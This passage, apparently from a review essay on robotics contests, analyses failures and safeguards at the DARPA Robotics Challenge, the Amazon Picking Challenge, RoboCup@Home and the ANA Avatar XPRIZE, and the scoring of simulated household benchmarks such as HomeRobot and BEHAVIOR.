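IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had bugs that remained after extensive testing in simulation and on real robots. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation or formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) would have helped much. They list physical effects that their models of even simple robots had got wrong, including heat, dust, ageing materials and friction that changes as hydraulic oil leaks. They wonder whether reliable robots will require orders of magnitude more testing in the real world, which would be hugely expensive. This seems too pessimistic about some of the bugs. An ordinary software test could have caught a mistake in handling headings, for example, because that mistake doesn't depend on dust or oil.

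The hardware was unreliable too. WPI-CMU's Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between breakdowns, and it was rare for both of its new electric forearms to work at once. The team nevertheless planned to handle the drill with two hands, because this was more reliable when both arms worked. It later called the decision a huge mistake. IHMC used one hand and completed the drill task on both days. To see the problem, suppose that a two-handed method works 95% of the time but both arms are available only half the time. It will succeed in fewer than half of all runs, and a clumsier one-handed method could easily beat it. (These figures are invented, as WPI-CMU could rarely test the task often enough to have real ones.)

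Heat was a more predictable problem. SCHAFT, which won the Trials, and KAIST, which won the Finals, had both put a lot of effort into cooling. Atkeson and colleagues believe that WPI-CMU could have kept its robot's forearms from overheating by planning the robot's temperature as carefully as its movements.

#### Losing contact and getting up

Teams had prepared for the periods of poor communications that DARPA had announced in advance, but not for an unscheduled failure. When WPI-CMU's robot lost its connection, it waited in front of the stairs while the clock ran. CHIMP reportedly lost its connection while driving on the second day and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues, who heard about the crash secondhand, point out that CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself.

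The rules let people help a fallen robot, but Atkeson and colleagues considered a disaster robot useless if people had to rescue it. They wanted future contests to forbid such help, as DARPA later did in the Subterranean Challenge.

### How WPI-CMU's robot stayed on its feet

WPI-CMU was the only team to attempt every task on both days without a fall or a reset. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues credit much of this to software that detected when the robot was about to push itself over. They argue that researchers had focused too much on how robots respond to being shoved. In Pomona, robots more often lost their balance by pressing too hard on a wall or catching on a door frame.

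The software treats the robot as a pendulum standing upside down on its feet. The robot can shift its weight to move the centre of pressure, the point where the upward force on its feet effectively acts. But this point can never leave the support polygon, the area enclosed by the outline of the feet. For movement in one horizontal direction, the model is

*a* = (*g*/*z*) × (*c* + Δ − *p*)

where *a* is the acceleration of the centre of mass, *c* its horizontal position and *z* its height, *g* is gravity and *p* is the centre of pressure. The correction Δ represents an outside force. A horizontal force *F* on a robot of mass *m* has the same effect as moving the centre of mass by *Fz*/(*mg*). Δ also absorbs any error in the team's estimate of where the centre of mass is.

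From this the software calculates the "corrected capture point":

*CCP* = *c* + *v* × √(*z*/*g*) + Δ

where *v* is the velocity of the centre of mass. If Δ is constant, the model implies that this point always moves away from the centre of pressure, and that it moves faster the further away it gets. To push it back, the robot has to shift its centre of pressure to the far side of the point. It can do this only while the point is inside the support polygon. After that, the robot has to take a step, grab something or fall.

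If a 150 kg robot with its centre of mass one metre above the ground drifts forward at 10 cm a second, its velocity moves the corrected capture point about 3 cm ahead of the centre of mass. A steady push of 60 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6 kg bag, adds another 4 cm. An alarm based only on the position of the centre of mass would miss both effects, so it would usually come too late. The ordinary capture point includes velocity but ignores the push. The centre of pressure responds to both, but its measurements are noisy and cause too many false alarms.

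The software had to estimate Δ because no sensor on the robot measured it directly. It compared the robot's motion with the motion the model predicted and treated the difference as a force. If the corrected capture point left a safe region somewhat smaller than the support polygon, the software cancelled all arm movements and froze the robot in its current pose, while the balance controller kept running. This gave the operators time to work out what had gone wrong.

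As the robot began to cut the wall on the second day, its right forearm failed, wedged the drill into the drywall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, which probably saved the run, and the operators steered it back to a stable position. They lost the point for the wall but went on to the next task. At the rehearsal, the padded cage around the robot's head had caught on a door frame as the robot stepped sideways. The walking software detected the sideways force and kept both feet on the ground instead of lifting one.

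The detector was only part of the reason for the clean record. On the first day, people spotted a bad step on the cinder blocks and stopped the robot. A camera on its knee showed one foot straddling two blocks, and the operators worked out how to free it. They had time because the robot took one 40 cm step every four seconds, about a quarter of the speed it could manage reliably, and at that pace it could pause at any point.

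Other teams had similar safeguards and still fell. IHMC's operators heard a beep when their robot's capture point was off by about 2 cm, and at 4 cm the software stopped the arms. IHMC says this prevented some falls, but its robot fell twice on the first day. MIT's software could make the robot take a recovery step or brace itself, but the team disabled it while the robot got out of the car because the robot could not estimate its position relative to the car well enough. MIT's robot had its first fall at that stage. WPI-CMU had also disabled its detector there, so the detector was not why its robot got out safely both times. The team had designed the exit so that the robot leaned on the car as much as possible, while other teams' Atlas robots balanced on one foot.

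Nobody repeated the runs with the detector turned off, which would have risked destroying an Atlas. The best evidence for the detector is the drill incident, where the team recorded the push, the freeze and the recovery. It is much harder to estimate how many falls the detector would prevent on another robot, or with operators in more of a hurry. IHMC reported that its robot walked faster and fell less often once its operators knew that a fall would not end the run.

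### What independent observers counted

DARPA also wanted an account from outside the teams, so it chose Boston Engineering, which published *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Guidelines and Best Practices*, to lead a group of independent researchers. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) describes how observers sat in the control rooms of the 20 teams that consented and watched all 23 robots on the course. The researchers divided each task into smaller steps, recorded attempts, times and critical incidents, and compared these results with how each team controlled its robot.

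The observers classified steps by how directly the robot acted on its target. Turning a valve by hand was first-order manipulation, cutting a wall with a drill was second-order, and driving a car was third-order, because the robot used the wheel and pedals to control a car with its own dynamics. This distinction helps explain why some similar-looking tasks differ in difficulty. Pulling down the lever in the surprise task took teams an average of 5 minutes 36 seconds, while moving the plug took 11 minutes 25 seconds. A robot that missed the lever could swing again, but one that dropped the plug had to retrieve it from near its knees.

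Norton and colleagues found that teams did better when they divided the work sensibly between operator and robot and combined several kinds of data in one display. A typical display placed a model of the robot inside a three-dimensional laser scan that the operator could view from any angle. It remained useful over a poor connection because updating the model to match the robot's movements took little data. But an out-of-date scan could mislead the operator. In a later chapter for Spenko and colleagues, the observers describe this happening with robots that went through the motions of gripping a valve that was actually beside the hand.

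That chapter also compares robots that had to balance actively to stand with robots that did not, which stood on wheels, tracks or four legs. All the differences below were statistically significant by the observers' tests.

| Measure | Stable robots | Unstable robots |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at steps of the door task | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Time on the valve task, relative to the average | 50% | 122% |
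| Falls per attempt while moving around | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Falls per attempt while handling objects | 0% | 6.7% |

By these counts, the stable robots fell while moving only about a quarter as often per attempt as the others. The self-reports could easily make their falls seem more common, because they list incidents without the number of attempts. Atkeson and colleagues, for example, were surprised at how many wheeled and tracked robots fell or nearly fell, and they name four.

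The statistics are less solid than they look because the tests treat every attempt as independent, although only seven stable robots and sixteen unstable ones made them, each contributing many. Teams also chose or received their robots for reasons that may have affected the results in other ways. Two of the seven stable robots scored nothing, so a wide base was not enough to score.

The observers also used what they had learned at the 2013 Trials to predict scores at the Finals, and they were right to within one point for 71% of teams. The teams' predictions of their own scores were right 45% of the time, and random guesses would have been right 31% of the time. So there was a pattern in which methods of control worked, and the observers saw it better than the teams did. This somewhat weakens the study, because it relies on the teams' explanations.

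Boston Engineering's guidelines also recommend minimising the number of operators, but NimbRo, with its nine people, was the fastest of the leading teams. Using fewer operators would be cheaper, and a fire service might insist on it, but the Finals provide little evidence that it makes a robot perform better.

### Are the operators to blame?

Atkeson and colleagues conclude that operators were the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance, and that improving human-robot interaction is the most cost-effective way to make robots work better. They suggest that the ideal interface might have a large green button to make the robot go and a much larger red button to stop it.

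The evidence for operator error is fairly good. Teams had little to gain from admitting that someone forgot to switch off a program, and all six of the top teams reported such mistakes. But the comparison with other causes is weak. Nobody measured what it would cost to improve an interface, a forearm or a vision system, so "most cost-effective" is an expert's opinion. Operators also found the objects, chose the footholds and checked the plans, so they would naturally make many of the mistakes. In its chapter for Spenko and colleagues, IHMC calculates that the operator's part took up 65% of its performance time. We can't tell whether operators were the weakest part of the system without knowing how often the robot would have got the same decisions wrong by itself, and in 2015 it would probably have done much worse.

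Atkeson and colleagues call their observations "anecdotal rather than firm statistical results" in the later version of their study. Teams reported voluntarily, after they knew how their runs had ended, and each decided for itself what counted as an error. A team that has just watched its robot fall will look for a cause and usually find one, but it has much less reason to examine a run that went well.

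That omission is serious because a successful run can include many near misses. During IHMC's eight-point run on the second day, its software had to speed up seven steps to prevent possible falls, partly because falls the day before had damaged the robot. IHMC knows this because it kept detailed records, but the teams did not produce a common count of near misses. With one, evaluators could have distinguished a robot that was seldom in danger from one that was rescued repeatedly, even if both scored eight points.

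### Which failures would a learned policy share?

In 2015, engineers wrote most of the plans and controllers by hand. A learned policy replaces some of this code, so some of the old failures should disappear. One of these may be the failure to use nearby objects for support. No robot at the Finals used the stair railing or put a hand on a wall to steady itself, although people do both without thinking. Using a railing makes climbing easier, but it was hard to program. In WPI-CMU's controller, each new point of contact changed the equations, which could make the commands to the joints jump suddenly, so the team had to write extra code to blend one set of equations into the next. A network can learn to use a railing without switching equations in this way, but it needs examples to learn from.

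Robots that run trained policies will probably still be brittle, but in a different way. KAIST's engineers could trace their problem to the length of a drill bit and then change a number. A policy trained with bits of many lengths might not have had the problem. But if it did fail with an unfamiliar bit, there would be no single number to change, and the team might not be able to tell that the bit was the cause. Testers therefore have to vary conditions such as bit length deliberately, because they cannot find a policy's limits by reading the code.

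Robots could also get worse at recovering from accidents. If a policy is trained only on successful demonstrations, its training data won't include a plug hanging by the robot's knees. Developers can add examples of recovery, but they have to anticipate the accident first, much as DRC engineers had to before they could write a plan.

The other categories depend less on how the robot chooses its movements. A forearm can overheat whether its controller is hand-written or learned. Ordinary software still has to read the cameras, convert coordinates and pass commands to the motors, so MIT's bug with headings could occur in a robot with an excellent learned policy. Communications matter whenever the policy runs on a distant computer or a person has to approve the robot's actions. Operators who no longer place footsteps can still give the wrong instruction or leave the wrong program running.

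WPI-CMU's detector uses only the robot's motion and the forces acting on it, regardless of why the policy chose a movement, so the same method could guard a robot running a learned policy against pushing itself over. But it detects only one kind of error, so it would not catch a robot that put clean plates in the bin without losing its balance. Freezing also helps only where standing still is safe.

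## Warehouse, home and telepresence contests, and the problem of narrow solutions

A team that knows the course in advance can build a machine specifically for it, as IHMC did by adapting the vehicle at the 2015 Finals. Amazon's warehouse contests had the same problem. Amazon ran them three times under different rules, so they show how far an organiser can push teams towards more general machines.

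### Twelve items from a shelf

In 2015 Amazon invited researchers to build robots that could pick ordered items off shelves, a job people do in its warehouses. At the first Amazon Picking Challenge, in Seattle, each robot had 20 minutes to move twelve named products from a shelf with twelve bins into a container, without human help. Teams knew all 25 possible products beforehand, from a box of crackers to a wire mesh pencil cup. Each robot received a computer file listing what was in each bin, but not how the items lay.

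*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the scoring. A correct pick earned 10 points if the item was alone in its bin, 15 if the bin held two items and 20 if it held more, plus up to 3 points for awkward items. A robot lost 3 points for dropping its target, 5 for damaging an item and 12 for removing the wrong one. The maximum score was 190.

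RBO, a team from the Technical University of Berlin, won with 148 points from ten correct picks and one wrong one. MIT came second with 88 points, and another team came third with only three correct picks and 35 points. The 26 teams picked 36 correct items in total, and half the teams finished without a positive score.

Some robots failed because of things their teams had barely considered. One did well in warm-ups, but in its scored run the glue bottle was in a low corner bin, and reaching for it wound the vacuum hose around the arm. Duke University's team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the ceiling lights. Some rubber ducks came in a plastic bag, which made them look quite different to a camera, so the organisers let teams choose which version to face. A warehouse robot would have to handle whichever version the supplier sent.

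*Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge*, by Eppner, Höfer and colleagues on the winning team, reports ten later runs with the unmodified robot, two on each of the contest's five shelf arrangements. The robot averaged 117.6 points with a standard deviation of 29.2, so its winning run was better than average. Nine of the ten runs would still have beaten MIT's 88, although that score also came from a single run.

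Repeated attempts were more useful for finding out what the robot could not do. It failed in all eight attempts to remove a large box that it had to tilt first. It also missed the small spark plugs nine times out of ten.

### Why suction worked

RBO's gripper was a vacuum-cleaner nozzle with a suction cup on the end. Correll and colleagues surveyed 25 of the teams and found that nine had used suction. Eight of those nine scored, compared with five of the other sixteen. Seven teams said they would use suction if they could redesign their robots.

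A gripper with fingers has to press on an object from opposing sides, so the robot must find suitable surfaces and line up its fingers with them. A suction cup needs only one surface. A vacuum cleaner also keeps drawing air, so a small leak does not break the hold. RBO's nozzle was thin enough to slip between items and push them aside. The team therefore did not need motion planning, in which software computes a collision-free path before the robot moves. Instead, its robot changed its movement when its sensors detected contact.

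The contest also happened to favour suction grippers. Amazon's bins held few items and were easy to reach into, and only two of the 25 products, the mesh cup and some foam balls, were hard to hold by suction. Correll and colleagues warn that these simplifications may have biased teams towards simple grippers. They also estimate that a person doing a harder version of the job can pick about 400 items an hour with very few errors, while the best robot picked about 30 an hour and failed 16% of the time.

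### Objects the robots had never seen

In 2016 Amazon put more clutter in the bins and added a second task, stowing items from a container onto the shelf. Team Delft, from Delft University of Technology and a robotics company, won both tasks. It had studied the 2015 results and combined a suction cup with a pinching mechanism, which together could hold all 39 products.

*Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) also describes a trick that the other leading teams used. They placed the container below the shelf and moved a board into place as a ramp, so that dropped items would slide into the container. This improved their scores without making the robots any better at holding things.

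The 2017 contest, in Nagoya, changed the problem much more. Amazon withheld half the items until 45 minutes before each run and gave bonus points for handling them, according to *Design of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System* (2017). In the stowing task, a new item earned ten points and a known item earned five.

Schwarz, Lenz and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* how their team, NimbRo, responded. In 2016 the team's robot picked up items only by suction, and people labelled photographs of whole scenes by hand to train its vision system. For 2017 the team added a second finger to each gripper, in case a new item needed one. It also built a turntable that photographed an item from twenty angles in ten seconds, and wrote software that pasted the photographs into artificial piles for training.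 The winner, an Australian robot called Cartman, learned from seven photographs of each new item. Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017) report in *Cartman* that taking and labelling these took about seven minutes, which left more than half an hour for training.

A team from MIT and Princeton avoided retraining. Its robot picked up whatever looked graspable, held it up to cameras and only then compared it with product photographs. *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (2017) reports a test in which several recognition programs each had to choose among ten known and ten new products.

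| Recognition program | Correct on known products | Correct on new products |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for known products | 99.7% | 29.5% |
| Tuned for new products | 56.8% | 82.1% |
| Decides first whether the product is known, then uses one of the other two | 93.6% | 77.5% |

Under the earlier rules, a team would sensibly have chosen the program in the first row, and its score would not have revealed the program's weakness. The 2017 rules made the combined program worth building. MIT-Princeton won the stowing task and was the only team to stow all 20 items. In 2015, another team had also picked items before identifying them, but it finished eighth. The method was less useful when teams knew all the products in advance.

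Teams could still prepare a lot when the objects were hidden, because they knew the container and the kinds of household product to expect, and they designed their own storage bins. Some later benchmarks also hide the layouts.

### From a contest score to an hour's work

Cartman won the 2017 final, which combined stowing and picking, with 272 points, and MIT-Princeton came fifth with 115. Cartman lifted an item in only 63% of its attempts, while two robots with success rates near 80% scored 170 and 30. Morrison and colleagues credit Cartman's error recovery. For example, it weighed each item to confirm what it had picked up, and had another grip ready if the first one failed.

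*What are the important technologies for bin picking?* (Fujita, Domae and colleagues, 2020) compared the top four robots in the stowing task by measures that matter in a factory or warehouse. The researchers came from the four teams and timed the robots from contest videos.

| Measure | MIT-Princeton | Nanyang | MC² | NAIST-Panasonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest points | 160 | 125 | 120 | 110 |
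| Attempts per hour | 156 | 148 | 112 | 200 |
| Successful attempts | 59% | 43% | 64% | 34% |
| Successful picks per hour | 93 | 64 | 72 | 68 |
| Average recovery time after a failure (seconds) | 15.7 | 18.9 | 41.2 | 14.0 |

MC² had the most reliable grasp but recovered slowly because it often repeated the motion that had just failed. NAIST-Panasonic failed in about two-thirds of its attempts but still completed more picks per hour than Nanyang, which beat it in the contest. Fujita and colleagues conclude that designers should put speed before success rate. The arithmetic does not quite support this, since picks per hour are attempts per hour multiplied by success rate, so doubling either has the same effect. Each failed attempt also risks crushing an item.

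They also calculate availability, the share of time a robot spends working normally. If *U* is its working time and *D* its recovery time, then

availability = *U*/(*U* + *D*)

because the number of failures cancels out of their longer definition. Their published figures put NAIST-Panasonic first, at 65%. But those figures divide working time by the number of successes, where the definition calls for failures. With the definition and the times they recorded, availability is 72% for MIT-Princeton, 56% for Nanyang, 54% for MC² and 49% for NAIST-Panasonic. That is the same order as in the contest, so Amazon's scoring was a better guide to this measure than the published comparison suggests.

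These runs lasted at most 15 minutes. Morrison and colleagues also ran Cartman for 7.2 hours on 17 items, four of which were not from Amazon's set. It made 863 attempts, of which 72% succeeded. A person had to step in about every 40 minutes, ten times to correct a mistake and once to reset a drive belt. The team gives Cartman's speed as about 120 picks an hour, but that matches its rate of attempts, and it made only about 86 successful picks an hour. The team also left out the mesh cup, which Cartman could not pick up when it lay on its side. The long run is therefore better evidence of endurance than of how many kinds of object the robot could handle.

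### A household contest with a jury

RoboCup@Home has tested household robots since 2006, in a mock home that the organisers deliberately do not standardise. Its long-term goal is a robot that can do all domestic chores by 2050. By 2013 one robot could open a bottle of beer and hand it to the league's founder, Tijn van der Zant.

*RoboCup@Home* (2019), a review of the league's first eleven years, warns that results alone can be a deceptive measure of progress, because the scoring criteria may change from year to year and may not reflect what the robots can do. Organisers have good reason to make tests harder once teams have mastered them, but scores may then fall while robots improve. In Amazon's contest, for example, the winner's picking score fell from 78% of the maximum in 2015 to 57% in 2016, when the bins were more cluttered and teams had five minutes less. Yet Hernandez and colleagues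 report that the average score of the top ten teams rose by 38%.

In *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home*, Matamoros, Seib and Paulus (2019) examine teams' methods and results. They compare what robots can do with the league's long-term goal and propose milestones for future contests. They suggest that after so many years, it is easy to become absorbed in the competition and forget what users need.

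The league's final also has an outside jury with members from several disciplines. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, the jury considers originality and presentation, usefulness in everyday life, and the elegance and success of the whole performance. Unlike a score sheet, a jury can reward something useful that the designers didn't think of. It could also mark down a device like Amazon's ramp. But jurors may be swayed by showmanship, and they can learn little about reliability from one performance. RoboCup@Home also lets teams choose some of their own tasks, as *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* points out, which makes those performances more like public demonstrations.

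EuRoC, a European contest for manufacturing robots, partly addressed this problem. In its freestyle stage, teams proposed their own goals and measures, but these had to pass peer review.

### Strangers at the controls

In the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, the operators were new to the robots. Teams built "avatars", remote-controlled robots through which a person could see, hear, handle objects and talk to someone elsewhere. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (Behnke, Adams and Locke, 2023) describes the contest, which ended in Long Beach, California, in November 2022. Judges operated the robots after less than an hour of training, and the team could only watch once a run began.

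Having a judge who was new to the robot operate it tested the controls more strictly than the 2015 disaster contest did, because teams there operated their own robots. An experienced operator can learn to work around a confusing display or an awkward joystick, so the fault may never show up in the score. A newcomer hasn't learned those workarounds, and the team cannot adjust its controls to suit one person. Amazon's contest used unseen products for much the same purpose.

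The finals took place on a 40-metre course designed to look like another planet.

| Task | What the judge had to do through the robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | Move to the mission control desk |
| 2 | Introduce themselves to the mission commander, played by another judge |
| 3 | Repeat the mission's goals back to the commander |
| 4 | Operate a switch to open a door |
| 5 | Travel to the next area |
| 6 | Find a full canister among empty ones by its weight |
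| 7 | Place the canister in a slot |
| 8 | Steer through a narrow passage |
| 9 | Use a drill to remove a door |
| 10 | Reach behind a barrier, find a rough rock by touch and retrieve it |

Each task was worth one point, and a run ended after 25 minutes or at the first task the robot could not complete. The operator could award up to three more points for the sense of being there, the quality of sight and sound, and ease of use. The commander could award two. Each team's better run counted, and time broke ties.

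Four of the 17 teams at the finals completed all ten tasks. The contest provides much less information about the later tasks than about the earlier ones, because a robot that failed the drill task could not attempt the rock task.

The organisers knew that some judges would be better operators than others, so they estimated each judge's skill from the semi-finals and gave every team two judges with roughly the same average skill. But since only the better run counted, a team with one excellent judge and one poor one probably had an advantage over a team with two average judges. The judges were also technically knowledgeable and had to confirm that they were not prone to sickness in virtual reality, so many ordinary users would find the systems harder to use.

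Teams could still prepare closely for the tasks themselves, because they received the task list and sample objects five months ahead, and the objects on the course were very similar to the samples. Fifteen of the 17 robots rolled on wheels, including a two-legged robot that its team had mounted on a wheeled base. The other two relied on walking, and both fell. Wheels suited the ten tasks, which involved no stairs, but would work poorly in many homes. Several teams conveyed the rock's texture to the operator as sound. That might be enough for sorting rocks, but a nurse who wanted to hold a patient's hand through a robot would need actual touch.

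### Do contests only produce narrow solutions?

Roy and colleagues argue that robotics challenges often lead to "point solutions", which meet the goal of the contest without solving the problem behind it. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. A contest has to set a task and a way of scoring it.
2. That task has convenient features that the wider problem lacks, such as a known shelf or a floor without stairs.
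3. A design that relies on these features is often cheaper or more reliable than one that does not.
4. Teams want to win and have little time, so they tend to choose such designs.

The winner is therefore likely to depend on features of the contest, and its score will overstate how well it would do elsewhere.

The contests support most of this. The ramp worked only because Amazon's rules allowed a container under the shelf. The recognition program was nearly perfect on known products but wrong on most new ones, which shows that a design can gain a lot by relying on a convenient feature and then fail badly when that feature disappears.

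Deciding which features count as artificial is harder. Nanyang's robot had storage bins that slid open to spread out a pile of items, which made them easier to pick. A company that owns its warehouses could install such bins everywhere, so the design is practical there even if it looks like a trick. A household robot couldn't rely on it, because it has to work in the kitchen it is given.

Eppner and colleagues defend specialised designs on more general grounds, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no method beats random guessing when its performance is averaged over all possible problems. Every successful robot must therefore rely on some assumptions. Eppner and colleagues expect the field to move gradually towards general solutions if teams state their assumptions, share them and revise them as the problem broadens. The theorems give this defence only weak support, because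 they average over every conceivable problem, including ones that could not arise in any physical world. They show that a robot needs some assumptions, but not that those assumptions must be as specific as a list of the 25 products on the shelf.

The better support for Eppner and colleagues is that teams kept relying on suction after Amazon changed its rules. RBO's assumption that nearly every object has a surface a suction cup can hold still stood, with an amendment for objects like the mesh cup. Fujita and colleagues report that by 2017 almost every team used either suction alone or suction with two fingers. Roy and colleagues themselves list suction cups among the general insights that challenges have produced.

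Suction also worked on products the designers had not seen, which is stronger evidence for it than its popularity, because teams read about earlier winners and copied them. Still, Nanyang's suction grippers could lift more than 98% of its practice items, but only 43% of its attempts in the contest succeeded. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that finding a clear surface in a pile was much harder than holding the item.

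This evidence does not show what warehouses later installed. Fujita and colleagues, who include engineers from Mitsubishi Electric, judge the robots with practical use in mind, but the robots they studied were contest machines. They also list needs that Amazon's contest did not measure, such as switching quickly to different products and running unattended for long periods.

There is therefore more evidence that the ideas behind these robots generalize than that whole robots do. Suction, picking before identifying, and checking an item's weight could be useful in other machines. Cartman was a frame built over a pair of open boxes, and its win in Nagoya was not evidence that it could do a different task, such as clearing a kitchen table.

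## Household benchmarks in simulation

Simulation makes it practical to test a robot on many different tasks. Organisers can set a hundred household tasks in several homes, repeat them thousands of times and keep some of the homes secret.

### How a simulated test works

The designers of a simulated benchmark build virtual homes, called scenes, and fill them with furniture and objects. The entrant's software receives images from the simulated robot's cameras and chooses the robot's movements, and a physics program calculates how they change the scene. One attempt at a task is an episode, and the arrangement it starts from is an instance. Two instances of the same task might have the plates in different places.

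The program stores the position and state of every object, so it can also check, without a judge, whether the robot has reached the goal. In the BEHAVIOR benchmark, the goal of the task "cook bacon" has seven conditions. Six each require a particular strip of bacon to be cooked, and the last concerns the refrigerator door. Such a check is consistent, but it covers only what the designers wrote down. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) points out that nothing in this goal requires the robot to turn off the stove. Burnt bacon also passes, because a strip counts as cooked once its temperature has passed a threshold.

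Resets are much easier in simulation than on real hardware. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe running about 9,000 episodes while preparing for one competition. Restoring a saved scene took about ten seconds, and 1,000 episodes cost about $300. But they had to restore the whole home, because an appliance the robot opened in one episode could otherwise still be open in the next.

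Entrants usually get some scenes to practise in, while the organisers keep others for the test. For the 2023 HomeRobot challenge, the organisers released 38 of 60 virtual homes for training and 10 for checking progress, and kept the other 12 for the test (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes*). The test homes also contained kinds of object that were missing from the public ones.

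Even when the test homes are secret, a team that can submit as often as it likes can get an inflated score by luck. Suppose a system's true success rate is 2%. In a test of 250 episodes it will succeed about five times on average, but if its team submits a hundred equally good versions, the luckiest will probably succeed ten times or more, for a score at least double its true rate. HomeRobot therefore allowed each team only five submissions to the final test and kept the results secret until the end. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) hid its leaderboard during the last week and retested the top entries on hidden instances. It also barred teams from repeating an instance and submitting the best attempt.

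### HomeRobot: one task in unseen homes

The HomeRobot challenge had a single task, to find a named object in an unfamiliar home and move it from one kind of surface to another. To move a cup from a couch to a chair, for example, a robot had to find the cup, pick it up, find a chair and put the cup down on it. The simulator, Habitat, did not model a gripper closing on an object, so the robot picked objects up with a high-level command. The simulated version therefore mostly tested searching, recognising, moving around and placing.

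Seven of the 21 teams on the final leaderboard beat the organisers' baselines. UniTeam, led from Bielefeld University, won by succeeding in 27 of the 250 episodes (10.8%). The second-best team succeeded in eight, and the better baseline in two (0.8%). Yenamandra and colleagues correctly call UniTeam's result a 13-fold improvement over the baseline, but that ratio rests on only two baseline successes. UniTeam's lead was clear, though most of the other differences could have been luck.

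Recognising unfamiliar objects was one of the two main difficulties. The vision software could assign very high confidence to a surface it had misidentified. In one of UniTeam's examples, it mistook a patch of floor for a table, and the robot would have put a knife there. UniTeam programmed its robot to ignore "tables" at floor height and set a higher confidence threshold for destinations than for objects.

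The other difficulty was recovering from errors. The baseline tried the four steps in order and never retried any of them. UniTeam's robot went back to searching if it failed to pick up the object, and it marked collisions on its map to avoid hitting the same chair again. UniTeam used the same object detector as the baseline and trained no new models, so its gain must have come largely from how its robot used the detector and responded to mistakes. Cartman won Amazon's 2017 contest thanks to a similar ability to recover from errors.

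### Three runs in a real apartment

The top three teams advanced to a final in a real apartment, where their software controlled a Stretch, a light wheeled robot with one arm. Each team got three runs, with a cup, a toy animal and a toy lemon to move. Under the written rules, any collision would end a real-world run, but the robots bumped into furniture so often that the organisers allowed up to three collisions. The organisers also ran their two baselines, one hand-designed and one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards.

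| System | Success in simulation (250 episodes) | Successful runs in the apartment (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| UniTeam | 10.8% | 1 |
| Rulai | 3.2% | 0 |
| KuzHum | 2.4% | 0 |
| Hand-designed baseline | 0.8% | 1 |
| Reinforcement-learning baseline | 0.0% | 2 |

Yenamandra and colleagues write that the simulation results "were predictive of the real-world results", citing UniTeam's successful run, but this holds only among the three teams. When the baselines are included, the system that came last in simulation came first in the apartment, and the simulation winner only tied with a baseline it had beaten in simulation by 27 episodes to two.

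The final had too few runs to show whether simulation ranks robots correctly. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The partial scores do not settle the question either. UniTeam is listed with 100% partial success in the apartment, although it completed one of the steps, putting the object down, only once. The organisers must have calculated this figure differently from the one in simulation.

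The final does support the more modest claim that simulation was good enough for writing a program that works on a real robot at least once. None of the three teams had a real Stretch to develop on, and the organisers ran the same submitted software in simulation and on the real robot. UniTeam's software still moved an object across a real apartment. It is much harder to establish whether developers can use simulation to find out which of two programs works better.

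### The BEHAVIOR Challenge and its Q-score

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford's Vision and Learning Lab first held in 2025, tests many tasks in a few homes, whereas HomeRobot tested one task in many homes. The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and people controlling the simulated robot took about six minutes per task on average. The standard robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms, with one camera on its head and one on each wrist. It has to control its grippers, which HomeRobot did not require.

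Entries are ranked by Q-score, which gives partial credit. In each episode the robot scores the share of goal conditions it has satisfied. The organisers average these scores over the instances of each task and then over tasks:

*Q* = (1/*T*) × Σₜ [(1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*s*ₜᵢ/*g*ₜ)]

where *T* is the number of tasks, *N* the number of instances of each, *g*ₜ the number of goal conditions in task *t*, and *s*ₜᵢ the number that the robot satisfied in instance *i*. If there are several acceptable ways to meet a goal, the program uses the one that the robot came closest to, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

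In the bacon task, a robot that cooks four of the six strips and leaves the refrigerator door as required satisfies five of the seven conditions and scores 0.71. If it does this in all ten instances, its Q-score for the task is 0.71 and its full-task success rate is zero. A robot that satisfies all seven conditions in three instances and none in the other seven instances has a lower Q-score, 0.30, but a higher success rate, 30%.

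Which robot is better depends on the task. Most people would rather have four cooked strips every morning than six on three mornings out of ten, but a smoke detector is useless if the robot carries it to the right room and doesn't attach it. The two measures also diverge in practice. In one round of tests, the 2026 runner-up scored 0.73 for sorting vegetables without ever completing the task, and 0.40 for cleaning a keyboard, which it completed in four episodes out of ten.

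### From 0.260 to 0.683

The Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, won in 2025 with a Q-score of 0.260 and completed about one episode in eight. The leaders did far better in 2026. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, by He, Ye and colleagues (2026), compares the rules and results of the two years. Their team, IF1001, came second in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
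| Virtual homes | 3 | 7 |
| Human demonstrations per task | 200 | 200 |
| Time limit | 2 times the human average | 1.5 times the human average |
| Hidden instances per task | 10 | 20 |
| Winner | Robot Learning Collective | The North Star |
| Winner's Q-score and full success | 0.260, 12.4% | 0.683, 48.2% |
| Runner-up | Comet | IF1001 |
| Runner-up's Q-score and full success | 0.251, 11.4% | 0.615, 41.2% |

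A team also called The North Star, from Huawei, had finished fourth in 2025 with 0.120.

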